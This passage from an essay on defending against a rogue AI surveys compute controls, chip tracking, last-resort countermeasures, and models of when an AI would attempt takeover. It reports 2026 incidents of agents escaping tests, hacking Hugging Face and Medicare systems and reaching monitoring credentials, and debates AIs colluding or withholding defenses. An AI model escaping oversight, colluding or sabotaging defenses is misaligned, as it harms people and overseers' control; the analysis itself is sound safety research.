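Chips also look easier to control than DNA or software. They are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Developers gather the chips in buildings that are hard to hide. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, at up to 700 watts each, can draw 70 megawatts before cooling, more power than 50,000 American homes use.

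Governments could use control of compute in three ways. They could limit who trains powerful AI, which is restraint rather than hardening. They could deny extra compute to an AI that has escaped its developer. In an emergency, they could shut down most of the world's AI chips, including those that lawful users depend on.

Cutting off computing power is unlikely to shut down an escaped AI, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory on those chips. That is enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, at one byte each, so an AI of that size could run on a single rented server. But it couldn't train a successor or run many copies of itself on one server, so restricting its access to computing power could still keep it small. This limit matters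 most against the second attacker Karnofsky describes, whose strength lies in numbers.

### Finding the chips

A registry would list every advanced chip with its owner and location. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed something similar for chips that leave the United States. Companies would have to notify the Commerce Department of every export, re-export and change of ownership. The proposal doesn't cover chips that stay in the country, where an AI that escaped from an American company might look for servers first.

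Owners can lie to a registry, so officials need a way to check where chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and nothing travels faster. If the answer gets back to a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds, the signal has gone at most 1,200 kilometers there and back. The chip is therefore within 600 kilometers, which rules out the Chinese city of Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther off, but can't make it arrive sooner. The speed of light limits a superintelligence too, but the check works only if nobody copies the secret key that identifies the chip.

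*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends such a system, backed by physical inspections. It concludes that the cost would be affordable but not trivial, and that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

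The main weakness of location checks against a rogue AI is that they don't reveal who is using a chip. If an escaped AI rents a server in Virginia under a false name, the chip will still pass the check because it is in Virginia, where it is supposed to be.

### Checking who rents them

Cloud companies could close that gap by verifying their customers, as banks do. They would have to decide how small a customer to check. If they checked only those who rent more than 1,000 chips, an AI could rent 500 from each of forty companies and have 20,000. Scattered chips are poor for training a large model, which needs fast connections between them, but they are good enough for running many separate copies. A lower limit would catch more of this but would mean checking many more innocent customers. Customer checks wouldn't stop an AI that broke into servers instead of renting them.

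People already get around controls on chips. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, some through universities and some through Southeast Asia. An AI with money and a few human helpers could use the same methods. This would take longer than renting chips openly, and the AI would depend on people who might reveal what it was doing.

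### Law and hardware in late 2026

American lawmakers have been working on these controls to keep chips from China, not from a rogue AI. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense act. Congress had not yet passed the act, but has passed one every year for half a century. One of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's better chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries.

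A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with rented computing power more directly. It would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies that rent from foreign data centers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill isn't aimed at an AI posing as an ordinary American or Malaysian customer.

The tracking requirement may also turn out to be weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. That version also lets the department use periodic audits instead of signals, and owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

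The technology seems to be less of an obstacle than the industry suggested. In March, Nvidia's trade association called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Soon afterwards, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

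None of this would let a government turn a chip off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the bill's text doesn't require mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow chips remotely, once manufacturers built in the means. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and a check of that license before the chip could connect.

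### Buterin's standby switch

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) goes much further. He would rather make people legally liable for harm their AI does, but if he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a component that lets it run only if it receives a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work on every device, so nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing them all. Consumer computers would be exempt.

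This all-or-nothing rule makes it hard to exempt armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disastrous superintelligence. He argues that the switch would do developers little harm until somebody used it. He thinks a 10- to 100-fold cut in computing power could decide a fast fight with a runaway AI.

Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body can stop it by refusing to sign. If each has an even chance of recognizing a danger, independently of the others, at least one will refuse 87.5 percent of the time. To keep running, an AI would have to win over all three bodies or steal all their keys. But a single body could also halt the world's AI industry over a trade dispute, and a machine that had just received its signatures would keep running for up to a week.

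The switch would also take years to become effective, because it works only on hardware built with it. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every year, every new chip has the switch and nobody retires old chips. The switch could then cut off half of all AI compute after one year, 90 percent after 3.3 years and 99 percent after 6.6 years. Replacing old chips early would shorten this but would be very expensive.

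The switch would also turn off most of the machines that defenders need, since Buterin relies on AI to find software flaws and warn people about manipulation. It couldn't reserve the remaining compute for defenders, because an escaped AI could also use the consumer computers and old chips that still ran. Even 1 percent of the compute may be a lot, since 1 percent of the copies in Karnofsky's calculation is still several million.

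### An AI with its developer's approval

Registries, location checks and customer checks would not keep computing power from an AI that was still working for its developer. Agent-4 in the AI 2027 scenario would pass all three, because its chips would be correctly registered and in the right place, and the customer would be its developer, OpenBrain. Agent-4 could go on designing its successor. If officials trusted Agent-4 as much as they trust Agent-5 later in the story, they would probably approve more chips for it.

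Buterin's switch could stop Agent-4 only if one of the signers refused to sign. That signer would have to act on suspicions like those the committee in the story overrode, and would also shut down every other AI company. A license that regulators could suspend for one company would be easier to use, but it would also be easier to waive for an army or a favored company. Buterin's all-or-nothing rule is meant to prevent such exceptions.

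### Better algorithms against a fixed limit

Compute limits also weaken over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, it offsets a cut by a factor of c after

t = ln(c) / ln(g) years.

The usual estimate of g comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), that paper found that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The MIRI post finds a much faster decline for models from 2023 to 2025, about 16-fold or 60-fold a year depending on how one combines the data.

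| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to offset a 90% cut in compute | Time to offset a 99% cut in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Buterin's two-year cut could therefore be very effective or nearly useless by its end. If efficiency tripled each year, it would rise ninefold in two years, and developers under a 99 percent cut would still have only about a tenth of the effective compute they started with. If efficiency rose 60-fold a year, they would be back where they started after little more than a year.

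Nobody knows which figure is right. The MIRI post forecasts a 20-fold gain over the coming year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Efficiency gains would take 6.6 years to offset a 99 percent cut in computing power at the lowest of those rates and about ten months at the highest. The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate almost tenfold, and much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

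The 60-fold figure also describes catching up with a level that other models have already reached, which may be easier than going beyond it. All these estimates come from years when researchers had more and more compute for experiments. A severe cut would leave them with much less, so efficiency would probably grow more slowly. AI could speed it up by doing more of the research. If AI doubled the rate of efficiency growth, the 4.2 years in the table would shrink to 2.1.

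*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that rising efficiency also means regulators have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years if efficiency tripled annually. If efficiency rose 60-fold a year, the run would take fewer than 30 chips after two years. Hardware performance for the same money also improves about 1.3-fold a year. Buterin accepts that his switch is a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. If the supercomputer is a million times as powerful as a laptop of the same date, that implies a gain of about 16-fold a year from hardware and algorithms together.

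Limits on compute can therefore slow an AI's growth for a few years. In the delay formula, they lengthen the doubling time instead of raising the threshold. People would have to use those years to build defenses that last longer.

### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

An AI that had already copied itself around the world might be running on millions of unregistered machines. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three countermeasures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens the survival of the government or of humanity, because only a threat that serious would justify the damage they would cause.

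The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that each sends out an electromagnetic pulse. At full strength, the pulse can induce 500 volts in a wire one centimeter long, enough to destroy small electronic parts. But a metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centers may offer similar protection. Each pulse is near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Iceland, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

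Nobody can find out how much equipment the pulses would destroy without trying it. They would probably cripple power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover sooner than people.

Shutting down the internet would stop an AI from spreading and coordinating its copies, if it worked. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

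- **Withdrawing routes.** The large network companies that carry traffic between countries could stop announcing how to reach one another. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably abroad.
- **Disabling the address book.** Thirteen root servers support the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their twelve operators have headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
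- **Cutting connections.** The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Any of these would also disrupt payments, emergency services and factories, and people would have to organize their response without the internet. They would still have to remove the AI from every machine it was on.

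The third countermeasure is specialized AI. One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt the rogue AI and delete it. The hunters could have whole data centers to themselves, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But people might have to give the hunters so much independence that they could become a second threat. A built-in off switch would reduce that danger, although the rogue AI might find and use it.

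Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain speculative. He considers using all three in layers, with the pulse as the last resort, but doubts that even this would be enough. He concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that it is therefore most important to prevent that situation.

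His conclusion doesn't cover measures that governments prepare together in advance. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and expects countries that had planned beforehand to have more options. RAND has also urged developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. With a registry and an agreed list of sites to disconnect, governments could cut off an AI's largest sources of compute without blacking out a continent. They would first have to find out which AI was responsible, then act while most of its copies were still at those sites.

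## Would strong defenses force early attempts that people could detect?

People have their best chance of stopping a rogue AI while it runs in only a few places. One argument for hardening is that strong defenses could make an AI reveal itself at that stage. The defenses make a takeover attempt unlikely to succeed until the AI is more capable. But its developer may soon replace it with a newer model that has different goals, so if it waits, it may lose its chance to act. On this argument, the AI acts too early, fails visibly and alerts everyone to the danger.

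If this is right, defenses could save people even if a superintelligence would get through them, because a weaker AI would have attempted a takeover first. But the same defenses might also lead an AI to wait or give up.

### When an AI would act early

Suppose an AI counts a successful takeover as 1 and a failed one as 0. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability p₁. If it waits, it is still in place later with probability s and then succeeds with probability p₂, so waiting is worth s × p₂. If it cooperates with people instead, it gets b. A b of 0.2 means that cooperation gives it a fifth of what a takeover would. The AI acts now if

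p₁ > b and p₁ > s × p₂.

| Situation | p₁ | p₂ | s | b | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defenses | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | Acts now and succeeds 30% of the time |
| Strong defenses | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | Waits, and takes over 16% of the time |
| Strong defenses, some reward for cooperating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Cooperates |
| Strong defenses, early replacement almost certain | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | Acts now and fails 90% of the time |

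Hardening can therefore postpone an attempt, deter it or expose it. In all three cases this AI is less likely to take over than with weak defenses, but people get a warning only if the attempt is exposed.

Whether the AI waits depends on which the defenses reduce more, its chance of succeeding now or its chance later. In the table, they cut its present chance by two thirds but its later chance by only a ninth, which makes waiting more attractive. If they halved both, to 0.15 and 0.45, the AI in the first row would still act now, and it would fail 85 percent of the time. Defenses that stop only weaker AIs tend to postpone attempts. To provoke an early attempt, defenses must also look likely to hold later. Air filters might meet that condition, but a round of software repairs probably wouldn't.

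The AI may also misjudge its chance of success. If the real chance is 10 percent but the AI believes it is 30 percent, it may attack when it would have done better to wait. Defenses are more likely to deter the AI if it knows about them and to expose it if it doesn't.

### An AI that needs to wait only briefly

The main objection is that a fast-improving AI can wait a short time and then win. Suppose a developer replaces its models every six months on average, at moments the AI can't predict. An AI that has to wait t months then remains in place with probability

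s = e^(−t/6).

With strong defenses, an AI might have a 10 percent chance of taking over if it acts now (p₁ = 0.1) and an 80 percent chance if it waits and is still in place (p₂ = 0.8). It then prefers to wait if the wait, t, is less than about twelve and a half months. In a fast takeoff it might need to wait only two weeks, which would give it a 92 percent chance of still being in place and about a 74 percent chance overall of taking over. If defenses stretched the wait to fifteen months, it would do better to act now. The argument that strong defenses force early attempts is therefore much stronger for a slow takeoff than for a fast one.

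Replacement also doesn't threaten an AI that can shape its successor. In AI 2027, Agent-4 loses nothing when OpenBrain switches to Agent-5, because Agent-5 serves Agent-4's goals. For such an AI, s is close to 1, so it has no reason to hurry. To prevent this, developers would have to keep models from influencing their successors, which is a containment and alignment problem.

### Deterrence by denial

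Buterin's argument in *My response to AI 2027* concerns an AI that is already powerful and has a lot to lose. The AI, Consensus-1, spends about three months covering prairies and ice caps with factories before it decides that the remaining humans are in its way. If it already has 95 percent of what it wants (b = 0.95), an attack is worthwhile only if it is more than 95 percent likely to succeed. To deter the AI, defenders need a slightly better than 5 percent chance of making the attack fail.

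This assumes that the AI would lose everything if its attack failed. If it would still keep 90 percent of what it wants after a failure, attacking becomes worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds 50 percent. Deterrence by denial therefore works much better if the survivors could do the AI serious damage.

Snyder-Beattie makes a similar case for masks and other protection against pathogens. He told 80,000 Hours that these could make biological weapons "less appealing for future AI systems". They could also make it less appealing to threaten to release a pathogen, which Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, suggests an AI might do to avoid being shut down.

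But Snyder-Beattie also describes an AI that would be hard to deter. It might gamble on crippling humanity with biological weapons and then rebuilding, with further attacks on the survivors. He credits this idea to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An AI that expects its developer to delete it has little to lose from such a gamble. Defenses might still make the attempt fail, but many people could die first.

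Attackers don't always weigh their chances carefully. Snyder-Beattie notes that the Soviet Union invested heavily in smallpox weapons despite the risk to its own population. He thinks this was partly because the weapons program had developed its own bureaucratic interests. Training might similarly leave an AI with habits that make it attack when a careful planner wouldn't.

### The attack on Hugging Face

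An early attempt helps people only if they notice it, work out what happened and respond. Two incidents in 2026 tested how well people can do this. In both, the agents were apparently trying to complete tasks OpenAI had set, so neither was a takeover attempt.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when a group of agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for solutions to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents entered the company's working systems on July 11 and that Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. By then, the agents had run their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

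*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI did not realize its own agents were the attackers until a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials that an internal investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them, and OpenAI then connected the attack with its own test.

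Better monitoring might have stopped the agents sooner. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognized the agents' behavior as unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Some were credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An AI trying to hide a takeover attempt might have used such credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

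Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. It tried to use leading AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, The Record reports. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, the company eventually used GLM 5.2, an openly released Chinese model, on its own machines. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

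OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Cotra, who helped investigate it for METR and Redwood Research, uses the same words in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and warns that it "might be the last one we get". According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organizations to examine only July 7 to 13, so their investigation did not cover the earlier warning signs.

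### The Medicare breach

The other incident had begun weeks earlier, and its target never noticed. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), OpenAI gave an agent a research question about public spending on medicines. The agent couldn't find the figures, so it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some nonpublic data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

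Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, or about three months after the breach itself.

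A defense that fails without raising an alarm doesn't expose the attempt. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the agent's breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", so the agent didn't have to be especially skilled to go unnoticed.

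However, the attack on Hugging Face did help people find the Medicare breach. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing past training runs after the July attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of security incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day on the review. This supports part of the early-attempt argument, because one visible failure led people to look for others.

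### How people responded

OpenAI has since become faster at noticing such incidents. It now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. Kwon said this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Stopping an agent can still take longer than detecting it. California alleges that on September 20 OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped from a training run, but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. Agent-4 in AI 2027 works about 50 times as fast as a human, so it could do 100 hours of human work in that time. An automatic stop would eliminate most of the delay, but it would also interrupt some harmless runs.

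By early October, OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, until it had stricter safeguards. The company accepted a substantial setback in response to incidents that did limited damage. But the pause applied only to OpenAI, and Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also broke into real systems during tests.

Governments have mostly responded with investigations. Senator Josh Hawley opened one in a letter to OpenAI on September 9 (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states has demanded answers. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, seeking penalties and a court order to change its practices. The state claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims.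 OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

If California's figures are right, outsiders didn't know about most of the warnings. Australia is considering a rule that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. The Australian government also plans to introduce a wider AI safety law in 2027. That would be quick for legislation, but a fast takeoff could begin and end before the law took effect.

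### Finding out who is responsible

Both incidents became easier to understand once OpenAI explained them. A misaligned AI might make its failed attempt look like the work of a hostile state, and people could then respond to the wrong enemy.

RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise examined this problem. Smith and colleagues ran it four times in 2025 with about 50 participants in all, including current and former US officials. In each two-hour session, participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the advisers learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

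The participants' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so they prioritized identifying attackers quickly.

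They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers the attacker might have entered. They wanted to set up a private channel to China before any crisis, and a way to communicate if an AI had compromised the telephone and internet networks. The exercise didn't test whether investigators could identify a rogue AI within a week, because the organizers told the participants the answer.

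Slow identification matters because an AI that survives a failed attempt can try again. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. People notice 80 percent of failures, identify the AI in half of those cases, and shut it down in half of the cases where they identify it. They therefore stop the AI after only a fifth of its failures. If it keeps trying, it has a 36 percent chance of eventually taking over. If people succeeded at each of the three steps 90 percent of the time, that chance would fall to 13 percent, even with defenses that were no stronger.

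## Can only an aligned AI of similar power stop a superintelligence?

Many possible defenses against a rogue AI depend on other AIs to repair software, check messages or hunt down escaped copies. Carlsmith considers the hypothesis that only one or more other superintelligent agents can keep a superintelligent agent from having a decisive strategic advantage. An agent here is an AI that makes plans and acts on them, rather than only answering questions.

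The hypothesis leads to an argument that hardening can't replace alignment:

1. A superintelligence can find attacks that only a superhuman search would turn up.
2. Defenders therefore need superhuman AI agents to find those attacks first, or to recognize them in progress.
3. AIs strong enough to stop a superintelligence could take over themselves if they worked together.
4. People are therefore safe only if those AIs don't want to take over, or can't coordinate.

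A government might use five superintelligent AIs to guard against a sixth. Even if they blocked every route the sixth could take alone, all six could agree to divide the world among themselves. If the argument is right, hardening can't reliably stop a superintelligence until somebody solves alignment, although it could still stop weaker AIs.

Carlsmith finds the hypothesis worryingly plausible but not obviously true. In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that even if defenders need superhuman ability, that ability needn't come from the same kind of agent as the attacker. Narrower or less capable AIs might supply it by working together, perhaps with human help.

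### Defenses that need no agent once built

A defense doesn't have to be smarter than the attacker to work. An air filter keeps catching particles, and a correct proof stays correct, whatever goals any AI has. If people can check a defense, as they can with formal verification, they don't have to trust the AI that designed it.

Some results are easier to check than others. A particle counter can show within minutes whether a filter works. A new vaccine is harder to test, because a harmful effect might appear only years later. Software repairs fall in between, because programmers can test whether a flaw reported by an AI is real, but not whether any others remain. The AI could report 99 flaws and keep the hundredth for its own use.

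A second AI can help if it decides independently what to report. If each AI hides a random one in a hundred flaws, the chance that both hide a given flaw is only 1 in 10,000. But if they agree on which flaws to hide, the second AI won't report any that the first one hid.

Passive defenses also can't respond to an attacker that changes its plans. A filter can't shut down a factory that is building drones, or warn officials that they are handing over too much power. Against an opponent that thinks much faster than people, defenders would probably need AI agents to do these things. The hypothesis is therefore weaker for airborne disease than for war or politics.

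### Many weaker AIs against a stronger one

The defenders' AIs might not need to match the attacker's ability if they have far more computing power. Suppose a rogue AI does four times as much work per chip as the defenders' AIs but controls only 5 percent of the world's chips. The defenders' AIs, running on the other 95 percent, would still do nearly five times as much work in total. The rogue AI would have to be 19 times as productive per chip to match them.

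This calculation assumes that extra workers can make up for less skill. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. With advice from strong young players, they held out for four months, but Kasparov won. Many weaker AIs could divide up a search for familiar kinds of software flaw, but they might all miss a new kind.

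Specialization could help the defenders too. A reader commenting on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, thinks a single AI is extremely unlikely to be better than most other agents, human and AI, because specialists tend to outperform generalists. But a superintelligence could run copies of itself that specialize in different tasks. The defenders' specialists would also have to cooperate with one another and stay on humanity's side.

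### Would the defending AIs side with one another?

Buterin's argument started a debate about such alliances in the replies to Kokotajlo's post. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, expects several misaligned superintelligences to be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and split the gains. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might take off, asks why they would make a deal with one another instead of with people. If even one sided with humanity, it could expose the rest. Davidson adds that people can back their offers with legal institutions, whereas an AI planning to lie and break the law gives its partners reason to doubt its promises.

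The number of AIs matters less than whether they decide independently. Suppose a plot needs twenty AIs, each with a 10 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret only 12 percent of the time. If they are copies of one model and all decide alike, it stays secret 90 percent of the time.

Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer an AI a large share of all future resources, which a resource-hungry AI might demand. Davidson replies that a few people could make an offer without the agreement of all humanity, and that some AIs might accept a modest one. Finnveden also thinks that once AIs were capable enough, people couldn't judge which were misaligned when each accused the others. The AIs might not have to trust one another if each kept enough power after the takeover to defend its share. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, argues that people couldn't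 enforce any deal with a superintelligence, because it would build hidden faults into any enforcement tools it gave them.

Bargaining therefore looks more promising with AIs whose claims people can still check. It also depends on the AIs having different goals. In the comments on *Six thoughts on AI safety*, one reader argues that if developers fail at alignment, their AIs will all be misaligned for the same reason. Another partly agrees, but thinks carefully chosen training data can make a real difference to an AI's values.

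If five developers each have an even chance of producing an aligned AI, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. If they all use the same method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance drops to 50 percent. A single aligned AI might also lose to four misaligned ones.

### Why good AIs might lose anyway

Even an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, might fail to protect people from a misaligned one. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that this would happen in many scenarios, because attack may be easier than defense, aligned AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act.

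An AI's owner may struggle to trust it even if it deserves trust. Suppose a company's AI reports that a rogue AI has captured a competitor's data center, and asks permission to disable the building. Waiting could be disastrous if the report is true, but acting on a false report would mean letting the AI attack a competitor. A careful owner would look for confirmation, but a fast attacker might not allow time for that. Restrictions on AI have already hindered defenders on a small scale, when safety filters blocked Hugging Face's attempts to use leading models to investigate the July 2026 attack.

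Defending AIs would also have to obey the law. As Barten and Martin point out in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a rogue AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people into helping it. A defending AI's owners are liable for what it does, and it would need a computer owner's permission to remove a rogue AI from that computer. A police AI might not need permission, but it could probably act only if the other AI had broken the law, and its powers would depend on the country.

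Governments could relax these rules, though Barten and Martin warn that this could create new dangers. They also list advantages that defenders may have, such as legal access to money and staff, public credibility and the authorities' cooperation. These could outweigh the freedom to steal while law-abiding people still own most of the world's chips and factories. The legal limits matter most if an AI gains power without breaking any law, as Agent-5 largely does in AI 2027, because defenders would then have no legal grounds to stop it.

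### Pivotal acts

Some people conclude that whoever first has a sufficiently powerful aligned AI should use it to prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky calls such a step a "pivotal act". His best-known example is having an AI destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips used for most AI, though he doesn't recommend this as a plan.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or societal resilience would be enough. He considers more extreme measures: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, relying on friendly AIs that nobody could correct or shut down, or building a massive defense system after an AI disaster. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these.

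Seth Herd worries about a world where many people have obedient AIs that can improve themselves, because the most vicious owner might attack first. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he predicts that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before such AIs spread, even if it is risky. A reader of the piece points out that people use "pivotal act" to mean either taking control of the world forever or only keeping any other AI from doing so. The second might be much easier.

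Anyone who did either would impose a decision on the rest of the world. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* objects to using AGI to change the world on these grounds, because billions of people would have had no say. Rival governments could also see a pivotal act as an attack and try to strike first.

Hardening and pivotal acts can also work against each other. If the world were so well defended that no AI could overpower it, an aligned AI couldn't forcibly shut down everyone else's projects either. So people who expect to need a pivotal act have a reason to want some defenses to stay weak. Distrust of whoever would carry out the act is a reason to strengthen them.

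### Can the second-strongest AI defend everyone?

Buterin wants to avoid the dominance that a pivotal act requires. In *My response to AI 2027*, he argues that building one dominant AI and trying to keep it aligned could make people less safe, because they would have no countermeasures if it became misaligned. His alternative relies on the second-strongest AI.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied that in AI 2027 the best AIs all belong to one coalition, so the second-strongest AI would be helping the attacker. Any new defensive technology would have to come from these AIs. If a vaccine or an air filter would block their takeover, they could avoid inventing it or supply a version that didn't work.

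Davidson thinks people might catch this kind of sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the fifty most promising defenses and ask human experts to make their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent defense that the AI had left out, the staff would have some evidence of misalignment and could train the AI to stop withholding ideas.

Kokotajlo expects the AIs to fund plenty of impressive defenses and leave out only the ones that would stop them. Experts disagree about which defenses matter most, so a missing one wouldn't prove bad intent. He compares this to OpenAI, which many people would like to accept stronger checks on its power, though they don't agree that failing to adopt any particular check proves bad faith. Finnveden thinks the staff would have much more influence if everyone at the company insisted on the defenses. Kokotajlo agrees that this would be a different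 situation, but in AI 2027 the company's leaders trust Agent-5.

He also argues that defenses against disease and hacking wouldn't be enough to win a war. France could have a perfectly secure power grid and still lose to a robot army built by the American and Chinese economies. Finnveden suggests that a government could buy military AI from several companies so that no single AI controlled all its forces, though this wouldn't help if the AIs colluded.

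### How close are the leading developers?

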